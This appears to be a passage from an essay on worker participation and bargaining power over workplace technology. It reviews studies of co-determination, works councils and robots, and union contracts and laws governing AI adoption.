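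They suspected that piece rates were the reason. In an invented example, a cutter gets 5 cents a sheet and cuts 200 sheets a day, which earns him $10. The new die slows him down to 180 sheets, at least at first, so he earns $9. It saves the owner 8 cents of material a sheet, or $14.40 a day, but the cutter gets none of that saving. Some workers told owners that the die was no good.

Atkin and colleagues then ran a second experiment among the firms that had the die. In a random half, they offered one cutter and one printer about a month's wages if the two could show the owner they knew how to use it. Adoption rose significantly. In the example, the owner could get a similar result by paying the cutter 6 cents a sheet. The cutter would earn $10.80 a day and the owner would still be $12.60 better off.

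The cutters didn't help design the die, so this case doesn't show that participation is useless. If they had taken part, they might have pointed out the problem with piece rates at the start. But a cutter who helped with the design and still lost a dollar a day would have had the same reason to call the die useless. The owners ran into trouble because they relied on the cutters' opinion of the die without giving them any reason to be honest.

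### Whether the tool gets better

Researchers have more often compared projects with more and less user participation to see whether it improves software. *The Role of User Participation in Information Systems Development* (He and King, 2008) combined the results of 82 studies in a meta-analysis and found that participation had a small to moderate benefit. The effect was stronger on users' attitudes and behaviour, such as satisfaction with the system, than on productivity.

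Bano and Zowghi (2015) reviewed 87 studies in *A Systematic Review on the Relationship Between User Involvement and System Success*. Of these, 52 found that involving users contributed to a system's success, 12 found that it did harm, and 23 were unclear. This count gives small and large studies equal weight, and journals may be less likely to publish studies that found no effect.

If people who helped design a system like it more but don't get much more done with it, participation may increase acceptance more than quality. A person who spent six months on a design is also likely to judge it kindly. Independent measures, such as errors made or patients seen, would be better evidence than users' ratings.

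*Technological Change at Work* (Litwin, 2011) studied how clinics at Kaiser Permanente, a large American health care organisation, adopted electronic health records. Clinics whose staff were more involved in decisions gained more from the system. Kaiser had bought the core software from an outside company, so staff mostly influenced how their clinic used the records and had less influence on what the software could do. Good management may explain part of the difference between clinics, as in other comparisons of this kind.

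Such averages can miss gains like the one in the Norwegian overtime case. Moving a deadline from Monday to Thursday gave people back their weekends, but the change would barely show up in a productivity study.

### Asking workers about AI

Developers and researchers now often describe AI projects as participatory. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2022), in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warn that the word covers very different kinds of involvement. People who label images for a few cents apiece help build an AI system, usually without recognition, while people who attend a workshop are consulted about it. Neither group has any power over the system, so a company can easily use their involvement to make a project look participatory, a practice known as participation washing.

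Delgado, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, reviewed 80 research papers on AI projects that involved the people affected, and interviewed 12 researchers and practitioners. In most projects, participants gave opinions on parts of the system, such as its interface or which factors a model should weigh. Few had a say in whether to build the system or what it was for.

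Bansler and Kraft predicted something close to this in 1994 for American firms without unions. They expected managers to adopt the Scandinavian methods that suited them and drop the idea that workers should be able to challenge managers.

Some newer projects involve workers earlier. For *The Situate AI Guidebook* (2024), Kawakami and colleagues worked with managers, AI developers and frontline workers at four American public agencies, and with community advocates. Together they wrote 132 questions for an agency to discuss before it commits to an AI project, including whether to go ahead at all. Frontline workers helped write the questions, but an agency can still hold the discussion without them, or hear their objections and build the system anyway.

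Ride-hailing drivers don't know how much of each passenger's fare the company keeps. *FairFare* (Calacci and colleagues, 2025) describes software that researchers built with a drivers' union in Colorado to find out. Over 18 months, 45 drivers contributed data on more than 76,000 trips, and organisers said the findings helped pass a state transparency law. Like the Norwegian metalworkers, the drivers learned about a system that their union had not designed, but the companies' software still set the fares.

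### Whether different tasks go to machines

Hardly any studies have measured whether worker participation changes which tasks get automated. One reason is that workers are sometimes consulted only after that choice has been made. If a publisher has already bought fact-checking software, a workshop with reporters can change how the software displays its sources, but not the decision to automate fact checking instead of transcription. Studies of such workshops therefore measure what the reporters could affect, which is mostly how much they like the result.

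Another difficulty is that researchers would have to know what the firm would have automated without the workers' input, and firms usually keep no record of proposals they drop after someone objects. If hospitals recorded every AI project they considered, who took part in the decision, and why the project did or didn't go ahead, researchers could see whether hospitals with nurses on the committee dropped different projects.

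An experiment could go further by having ten newsrooms each choose three tasks to automate from the same list of twelve. In five newsrooms, chosen at random, reporters would vote alongside managers, and in the others managers would decide alone. Ten newsrooms are too few to detect anything but a large difference, so the trial would need to recruit one or more newspaper chains. It would also test only the choice among existing tools, which the graphic workers had found too narrow before they started designing their own.

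## What happened when workers had bargaining or legal power over technology

Workers who helped design technology mostly gave advice, which managers could ignore. Laws and union contracts can give workers enforceable powers, such as seats on a board, a veto over dismissals or the right to negotiate before managers introduce a machine. The best evidence is on legal powers, because a change in the law sometimes lets economists compare similar firms with and without worker representatives.

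### Seats on the company board

Owners may invest less if workers can claim part of the return, a problem economists call hold-up. Suppose a machine costs $100,000, will earn $120,000 and has no resale value. Once the owner has bought it, workers with enough power can demand a share of what it earns. If they get a quarter, or $30,000, the owner keeps $90,000 and loses $10,000. An owner who foresees this will buy the machine only if workers can take less than $20,000.

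Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2019) tested this in *Labor in the Boardroom* using a German reform. A German company's supervisory board appoints and dismisses the executives and often has to approve large investments. Until August 1994, nearly every stock corporation had to give a third of the board's seats to directors elected by its workers. Parliament then dropped the rule for new stock corporations with up to 500 employees, but existing ones had to keep their worker directors.

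The economists compared firms founded in the two years before the change with those founded in the two years after. Firms didn't choose whether to have worker directors, since that depended on their founding date, and there was no sign that founders had timed their paperwork to avoid the rule. This makes the study much more convincing than a comparison of firms that welcomed worker directors with firms that didn't.

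Firms with worker directors had at least 50% more buildings, machinery and other fixed assets per worker. The estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range from about no difference to more than twice as much. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the prediction that worker directors drive investment away.

Worker directors hardly changed pay. Firms with them paid between 0.4% and 2.3% more, depending on the method, and Jäger and colleagues could rule out a difference of more than about 4%. Worker directors didn't give workers a larger share of their firm's success either. Among firms without worker directors, one that produced 10% more per worker paid about 0.7% more, and the link was almost the same in firms with them. If workers take no more than before, owners have no reason to invest less for fear that workers will take the returns.

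Owners keep the majority on these boards, and worker directors have a legal duty to the company, which may explain why they won so little in pay. They may also care more than shareholders do about a plant's long-term future. They may instead be helping managers build a bigger company at the shareholders' expense, though the study found no effect on profits.

A Finnish law gave workers even less formal power. From 1991, workers in firms with at least 150 employees had a right to be represented in management. Most firms and workers agreed on an advisory council. If they couldn't agree, workers got a fifth of the seats on a board or management body that the firm chose. Harju, Jäger and Schoefer (2024), in *Voice at Work*, compared firms above and below the threshold, before and after the law. The worker representatives surveyed didn't think they had direct power over decisions.

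Output per worker rose by about 7% in the firms the law covered. About 14% fewer workers lost their jobs and became unemployed or left the workforce, but workers were no less likely to quit. A deep recession hit Finland in these years, so the effect on job losses might be smaller in normal times. Harju and colleagues think that managers and workers who share information can avoid some layoffs. For example, if a firm can show that its orders have collapsed, its workers may accept shorter hours.

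Neither study recorded which machines firms bought. They are good evidence that giving workers a modest share of power doesn't ruin firms, but they don't show whether it changes which tasks firms automate.

### Works councils and robots

German works councils have more power over daily work than worker directors do. Employers must consult them about new technology and need their agreement on matters such as working hours and the monitoring of staff. A council can also block a dismissal unless a labour court overrules it.

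Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker (2025), in *Organized Labor Versus Robots?*, studied German plants that installed their first robots between 2015 and 2018. They paired each production worker in these plants with a similar worker in a plant without robots and followed both for three years. They did this separately for plants with and without a works council. The table shows how workers in the plants with new robots fared compared with the workers they were paired with.

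| | Plants with a works council | Plants without one |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of still working at the plant | About 4 points higher | No clear change |
| Chance of having a job anywhere | No change | About 1 point lower |
| Pay of workers in routine manual jobs who stayed | Roughly unchanged | Lower |

Workers aged 55 and over faced the greatest risk. In plants without a council, they were about 3 percentage points less likely to have a job three years after the robots arrived, while younger workers who left mostly found new jobs.

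Councils affected who kept their jobs only where firms could easily hire replacements. Where labour was scarce, plants without a council kept their workers too, so scarcity protected workers from losing their jobs about as well as a council did.

Plants with councils were no less likely to adopt robots than plants without them, had about as many per worker, and used them for similar purposes. But the share of their robots that were caged, meaning large, versatile machines that work behind a safety fence, was about 17 percentage points higher. The cheaper alternative is often a collaborative robot, which works next to people. Economists who want AI to collaborate with workers might have expected councils to prefer collaborative robots.

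Plants with councils also became more productive after the robots came. Before, they produced about 12% more value per worker than similar plants without councils, a gap small enough to be chance. Afterwards, they produced 30% more. The share of workers who received training was 5 points higher in plants with councils before the change and almost 15 points higher during it.

Findeisen and colleagues suggest that a council makes the firm bear part of the cost of displacing people, which makes so-so automation unprofitable. In the earlier example, the $27 machine saves the publisher $3 an hour. If the publisher had to make up 60% of the reporter's $6 loss, or $3.60, it would not automate the task. It would still buy an $18 machine, which saves $12.

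That explanation is incomplete, because plants with councils buy robots no less often than plants without them. Perhaps the councils mainly affected which robots the plants bought and how well their staff learned to use them. The comparison of robots covers only 187 plants. Workers must also take the initiative to set up a council, so plants that have one may differ in other ways. Findeisen and colleagues present this part of their work as descriptive.

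### Representation across Europe

*Advanced Technologies and Worker Voice* (Belloc, Burdin and Landini, 2023) used a 2019 survey of more than 20,000 European workplaces. About a quarter had a union, works council or other official body representing employees. Among otherwise similar workplaces, those with representation were 1.4 percentage points more likely to use robots and 3.8 points more likely to use software that analyses data to improve production or services. Across all workplaces, only 7% used robots and 45% used such software.

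The link between worker representation and automation was strongest in countries with weak employment protection, and the survey answers connect it to representatives' influence on training and the organisation of work. The link would be bad news for workers if firms were automating because representatives had made labour expensive or inflexible, or to weaken the representatives. But it should then be stronger in workplaces with a history of strikes or where representatives have more say over dismissals, and it wasn't.

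The link between representation and robots came mainly from industries where more people do unpleasant or physically demanding work. Belloc and colleagues also cite research in which German plants with works councils used fewer digital technologies, except where many employees did physically demanding jobs. Both results suggest that representatives are more willing to accept machines that might spare people hard physical work. But the data cover whole industries and plants, so they don't show that the robots took over the unpleasant tasks.

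The survey's main weakness is that large, stable firms are more likely to have both representatives and robots, and the researchers can adjust only for the differences they measured. They therefore also compared Italian firms just above and just below 15 employees, the size above which workers can demand official representation. These firms should otherwise be similar. Representation had no clear effect on buying robots, but it raised purchases of advanced digital tools by 6 points. The results varied with the method and the technology, so they are better evidence that representation doesn't reduce adoption than that it increases it.

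### Early evidence on AI

There is much less evidence on AI. A study summarised on a University of British Columbia blog found that unionised firms invested more cautiously in AI, especially where workers felt less secure in their jobs. Their AI investments added more to the value of the firm, particularly where relations with staff were good. This could be because unions make firms drop weak projects, but a firm that invests less in AI may simply have started with its best projects, whether or not a union examined them.

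German firms will be a better test because of their works councils, but simply comparing workplaces with and without councils would be misleading. *Künstliche Intelligenz in deutschen Betrieben* (Friedrich and Kagerl, 2026) reports that the share of German workplaces using generative AI rose from 5% in 2023 to 24% in 2025, and that large workplaces were among the most likely to use it. Large workplaces are also the most likely to have a works council, so an effect of size could look like an effect of the council. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Worker Voice and AI Adoption* describes a project, running until September 2028, that will combine company records with new surveys to find out how firms with councils use AI and which kinds they adopt.

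### The hotel workers' contracts

Contracts can cover matters that the law leaves to managers. UNITE HERE, a union of hotel, casino and food service workers, published a report in September 2026 about its bargaining over technology. *UNITE HERE report shows workers can take on tech giants and win* (Harrison, 2026) describes what led to the report.

Hotel housekeepers used to work from a paper list and choose the order of their rooms, mixing rooms that needed heavy cleaning after checkout with lighter ones where guests were staying. Some hotels then introduced an app that assigned them one room at a time and put important guests' rooms first. Housekeepers had to push loaded carts back along corridors they had just left.

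The app automated planning the day, a task that no hotel would have listed as a separate job. The housekeepers still did the cleaning, which became harder. This is a modern case of the split between planning and doing that Braverman described.

The union decided that bargaining over one device at a time was hopeless because the devices changed too quickly. When contracts covering nearly 100,000 hotel workers were about to expire in 2018, it demanded a procedure that would apply to any new technology. Under the clauses it won,

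- managers must give up to six months' notice and explain what the technology does;
- they must negotiate before using it, whether it replaces workers or only changes their work;
- jobs that the technology creates stay under the union contract, and the employer pays for training; and
- displaced workers get severance pay and a right to be recalled.

The hotels resisted. Technology was among the last issues settled in Las Vegas, where workers were preparing to strike, and at Marriott, where they struck for over 100 days across seven cities. By the end of 2019, about a quarter of the union's members had such rights, and about two thirds have them now.

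Housekeepers in Las Vegas collected their own data on the app that planned their work, and won back the right to do the planning, which was the part of the job they cared about. Their contract gave them no veto over the app, but they used its rights to notice, information and negotiation to get this change. This is one of the few documented cases in which bargaining changed which task a machine did.

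Casinos also installed machines that dispense drinks automatically. Cocktail servers recorded the bartending work they still had to do, and arbitrators gave them the largest awards in the union's history. The awards made the machines unprofitable. For example, if a dispenser saved a casino $8 an hour in bartenders' pay but the casino owed servers $10 an hour for the work passed on to them, the casino would lose money by using it. Here the union changed the order of automation through the cost rule itself, by making employers pay for work they had been getting free.

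These are the union's own success stories, and Harrison writes for People's World, an outlet sympathetic to unions. Neither the union nor Harrison counts the negotiations that achieved nothing. A hotel that has to negotiate can wait out the talks and install the technology anyway, unless workers are ready to strike.

### What other contracts control

Few union clauses on technology determine who does a task. Most require notice, protect pay or limit how employers use a tool. Allwork.Space's *Union contracts emerge as one of workers strongest AI protections* (2026) describes agreements for American screen actors and for workers at ZeniMax, a Microsoft-owned video game company. The table compares these with the hotel contracts and two older agreements, one that film and television writers reached in 2023 and one that dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts ratified in 2025.

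| Workers | What the clause does | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel workers | Requires notice and negotiation, with training and severance pay | Notice and terms |
| ZeniMax staff | Requires AI to support employees rather than replace them, and notice and negotiation beforehand | Notice and the purpose of a tool |
| Screen actors | Bars studios from replacing a performer with an AI replica without consent | Who does the task, performer by performer |
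| Screenwriters | Denies AI text the status of a writer's work and stops studios from requiring writers to use AI | Credit, pay and the use of a tool |
| Dockworkers | Bars fully automated equipment and requires agreement on staffing before ports add semi-automated equipment | Who does the task |

The dockworkers' clause comes closest to a veto. It keeps a person on each machine but barely addresses whether the work is good or safe, so an advocate of meaningful work might want to automate some of the tasks it protects. Companies that ship goods would benefit if automation made ports cheaper, but they take no part in the negotiations.

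Under the writers' clause, a studio that gives a writer an AI draft to rewrite can't treat the draft as someone else's script and pay the writer less. This removes one reason for studios to use AI, which is to pay for a rewrite instead of a more expensive first draft. Writers can still choose to use AI themselves if the studio agrees, so each writer can decide what counts as drudgery, which a single rule for the whole occupation can't allow.

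ZeniMax's clause has the most ambitious wording but is perhaps the hardest to enforce. A tool that helps ten testers do the work of twelve supports all ten. If two people then leave and the company doesn't fill their jobs, the union would have to show that the tool replaced them.

Hyundai's union in South Korea has asked for a stronger right. In January 2026, it warned that not one humanoid robot would enter its workplaces without a labour-management agreement. Hyundai planned to use the robots first at its plant in the American state of Georgia, where the union represents no workers. A union can therefore keep a machine out of its own plants and still lose work to a plant elsewhere that uses it.

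### A refusal in Ontario

Hospital workers in Ontario can't legally strike, so when bargaining fails, an arbitration board sets the terms of their contract. In 2026, the Ontario Public Service Employees Union asked such a board to make hospitals give notice whenever they expected to use AI. Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table* (2026) reports that the board rejected the request on August 17. The contract covers 14,000 employees in 57 hospitals.

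The board reasoned that the contract's existing article on technological change was worded broadly enough to cover AI. The hospitals' existing duties therefore still apply, which makes the decision less of a defeat than it sounds. But the union had asked for notice whenever a hospital expected to use AI, and a general article may leave room to argue about whether a new scheduling program counts as a technological change.

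The case also shows how much the power behind a demand matters. The hotel workers asked for more than notice and got it after a strike, while the hospital workers asked only for notice and had to persuade three arbitrators that they needed it.

Employers elsewhere in Canada have refused even to discuss AI, according to union officials. In *Should Workers Get to Bargain on AI?*, Phan Nay (2026) quotes Crystal Braunwarth of the British Columbia Federation of Labour, who says employers argue that AI is moving too fast for anyone to know what it is. She points out that film workers in the province have had a contract that defines AI for years. The employers' worry is reasonable for a clause that lists particular tools, but much less so for one like the hotel workers', which sets a procedure for dealing with future tools.

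### The law in December 2026

German law gives workers the most power of the laws considered here, but it gives works councils more power over monitoring than over the choice of tasks. Covington's *German co-determination framework for employers (As of July 2026)* (2026), a law firm's guide for its clients, advises companies to work out early whether they must involve the council in an AI project. Three rights in the Works Constitution Act matter most.

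- **Agreement.** An employer needs the council's consent to introduce technical systems that monitor workers' behaviour or performance. The courts apply this to any system capable of such monitoring, even if the employer doesn't intend it.
- **Information.** An employer must tell the council about plans to use AI in good time and discuss the effects on employees.
- **Expert advice.** Since 2021, the law has treated an outside expert as necessary whenever a council has to assess AI, so the employer has to pay.

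Most workplace software records who used it and when, so the council's right to agree covers much of it. A publisher whose transcription program logs each reporter's use would need the council's consent. The council could use that power to bargain about jobs, which it might care about far more than the logs. But if the program recorded nothing about the reporters, this right wouldn't apply, even if the program replaced all of them. In 2024, a Hamburg court rejected a council's attempt to stop staff from using ChatGPT, partly because they used private accounts that the employer couldn't see.

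The European Union's AI Act requires less. Before employers use a "high-risk" AI system at work, they must inform the affected workers and their representatives. High-risk systems include those that choose job applicants, evaluate staff or assign tasks according to people's behaviour. The duty therefore applies to AI that manages people but not to AI that takes over their tasks, such as a program that checks facts in place of a reporter. It was due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems of this kind until December 2027 at the latest.

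EU member states also had until December 2, 2026 to adopt a directive on platform work, such as food delivery and ride-hailing through apps. It requires platforms to inform and consult workers' representatives about automated systems that monitor people or make decisions about them. In December 2025, the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose similar rules for all employers. The Commission planned to address algorithmic management, the use of software to direct and assess workers, in a Quality Jobs Act.

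The United States has no general law that gives workers a say over AI. The Economic Policy Institute wants Congress to pass the PRO Act, which would make it easier to form a union and would penalise employers who retaliate against organisers. The House passed versions of it in 2020 and 2021, but the Senate did not. A narrower bill, which Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley introduced in November 2025, would make large companies report jobs lost to AI to the Labor Department. The reports would improve the evidence on job losses but wouldn't give workers any influence over what gets automated.

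The PRO Act would let unions decide what to bargain for, so it could lead to clauses about notice, pay or the choice of tasks. The European rules cover a specific subject, usually monitoring, and protect even workers who could never win a strike over it.

### Workers without a representative

Unions represented about 16.5 million American workers in 2025, the most in 16 years but only 11.2% of the workforce, according to Allwork.Space. About 130 million workers have no union to represent them, according to Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026). Computer and finance occupations have some of the lowest rates of union representation. AI developers have concentrated most on programming, so the people whose tasks they targeted first are among the least likely to have a contract that covers AI.

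Scarce skills have protected many programmers who have no union, much as scarce labour protected German production workers who had no works council. That protection lasts only while the skills are scarce, and an AI system that can do the work makes them less scarce. A union contract stays in force when workers become easier to replace, though the union may lose the power to renew it.

Even in Germany, works councils cover only about 40% of the workforce. In 2015, they covered 89% of workers in plants with more than 500 employees but only 9% in plants with 50 or fewer. A worker in a small firm who disagrees with the owner about a machine has little bargaining power beyond the threat to leave, though owners and staff may have closer relations in small firms.

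Protecting a firm's current workers can hurt people who might otherwise be hired. Findeisen and colleagues found that plants with and without councils grew by similar amounts after they adopted robots, but those with councils hired fewer new people. Suppose two plants with 100 workers each grow to 105 over three years. In the plant without a council, 12 people leave and 17 join. In the plant with one, 8 leave and 13 join, so four more workers keep their jobs and four fewer people are hired.

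Keeping current workers instead of hiring new ones may still be a good exchange. Older workers struggled to find new jobs after leaving, while younger ones mostly found them, so a job may be worth more to the person who keeps it than to the applicant who would have taken it. The exchange looks worse if the applicant is a beginner who needs a first job to learn the trade. Findeisen and colleagues followed the workers already in the plants, and nobody knows what happened to the people the plants didn't hire.
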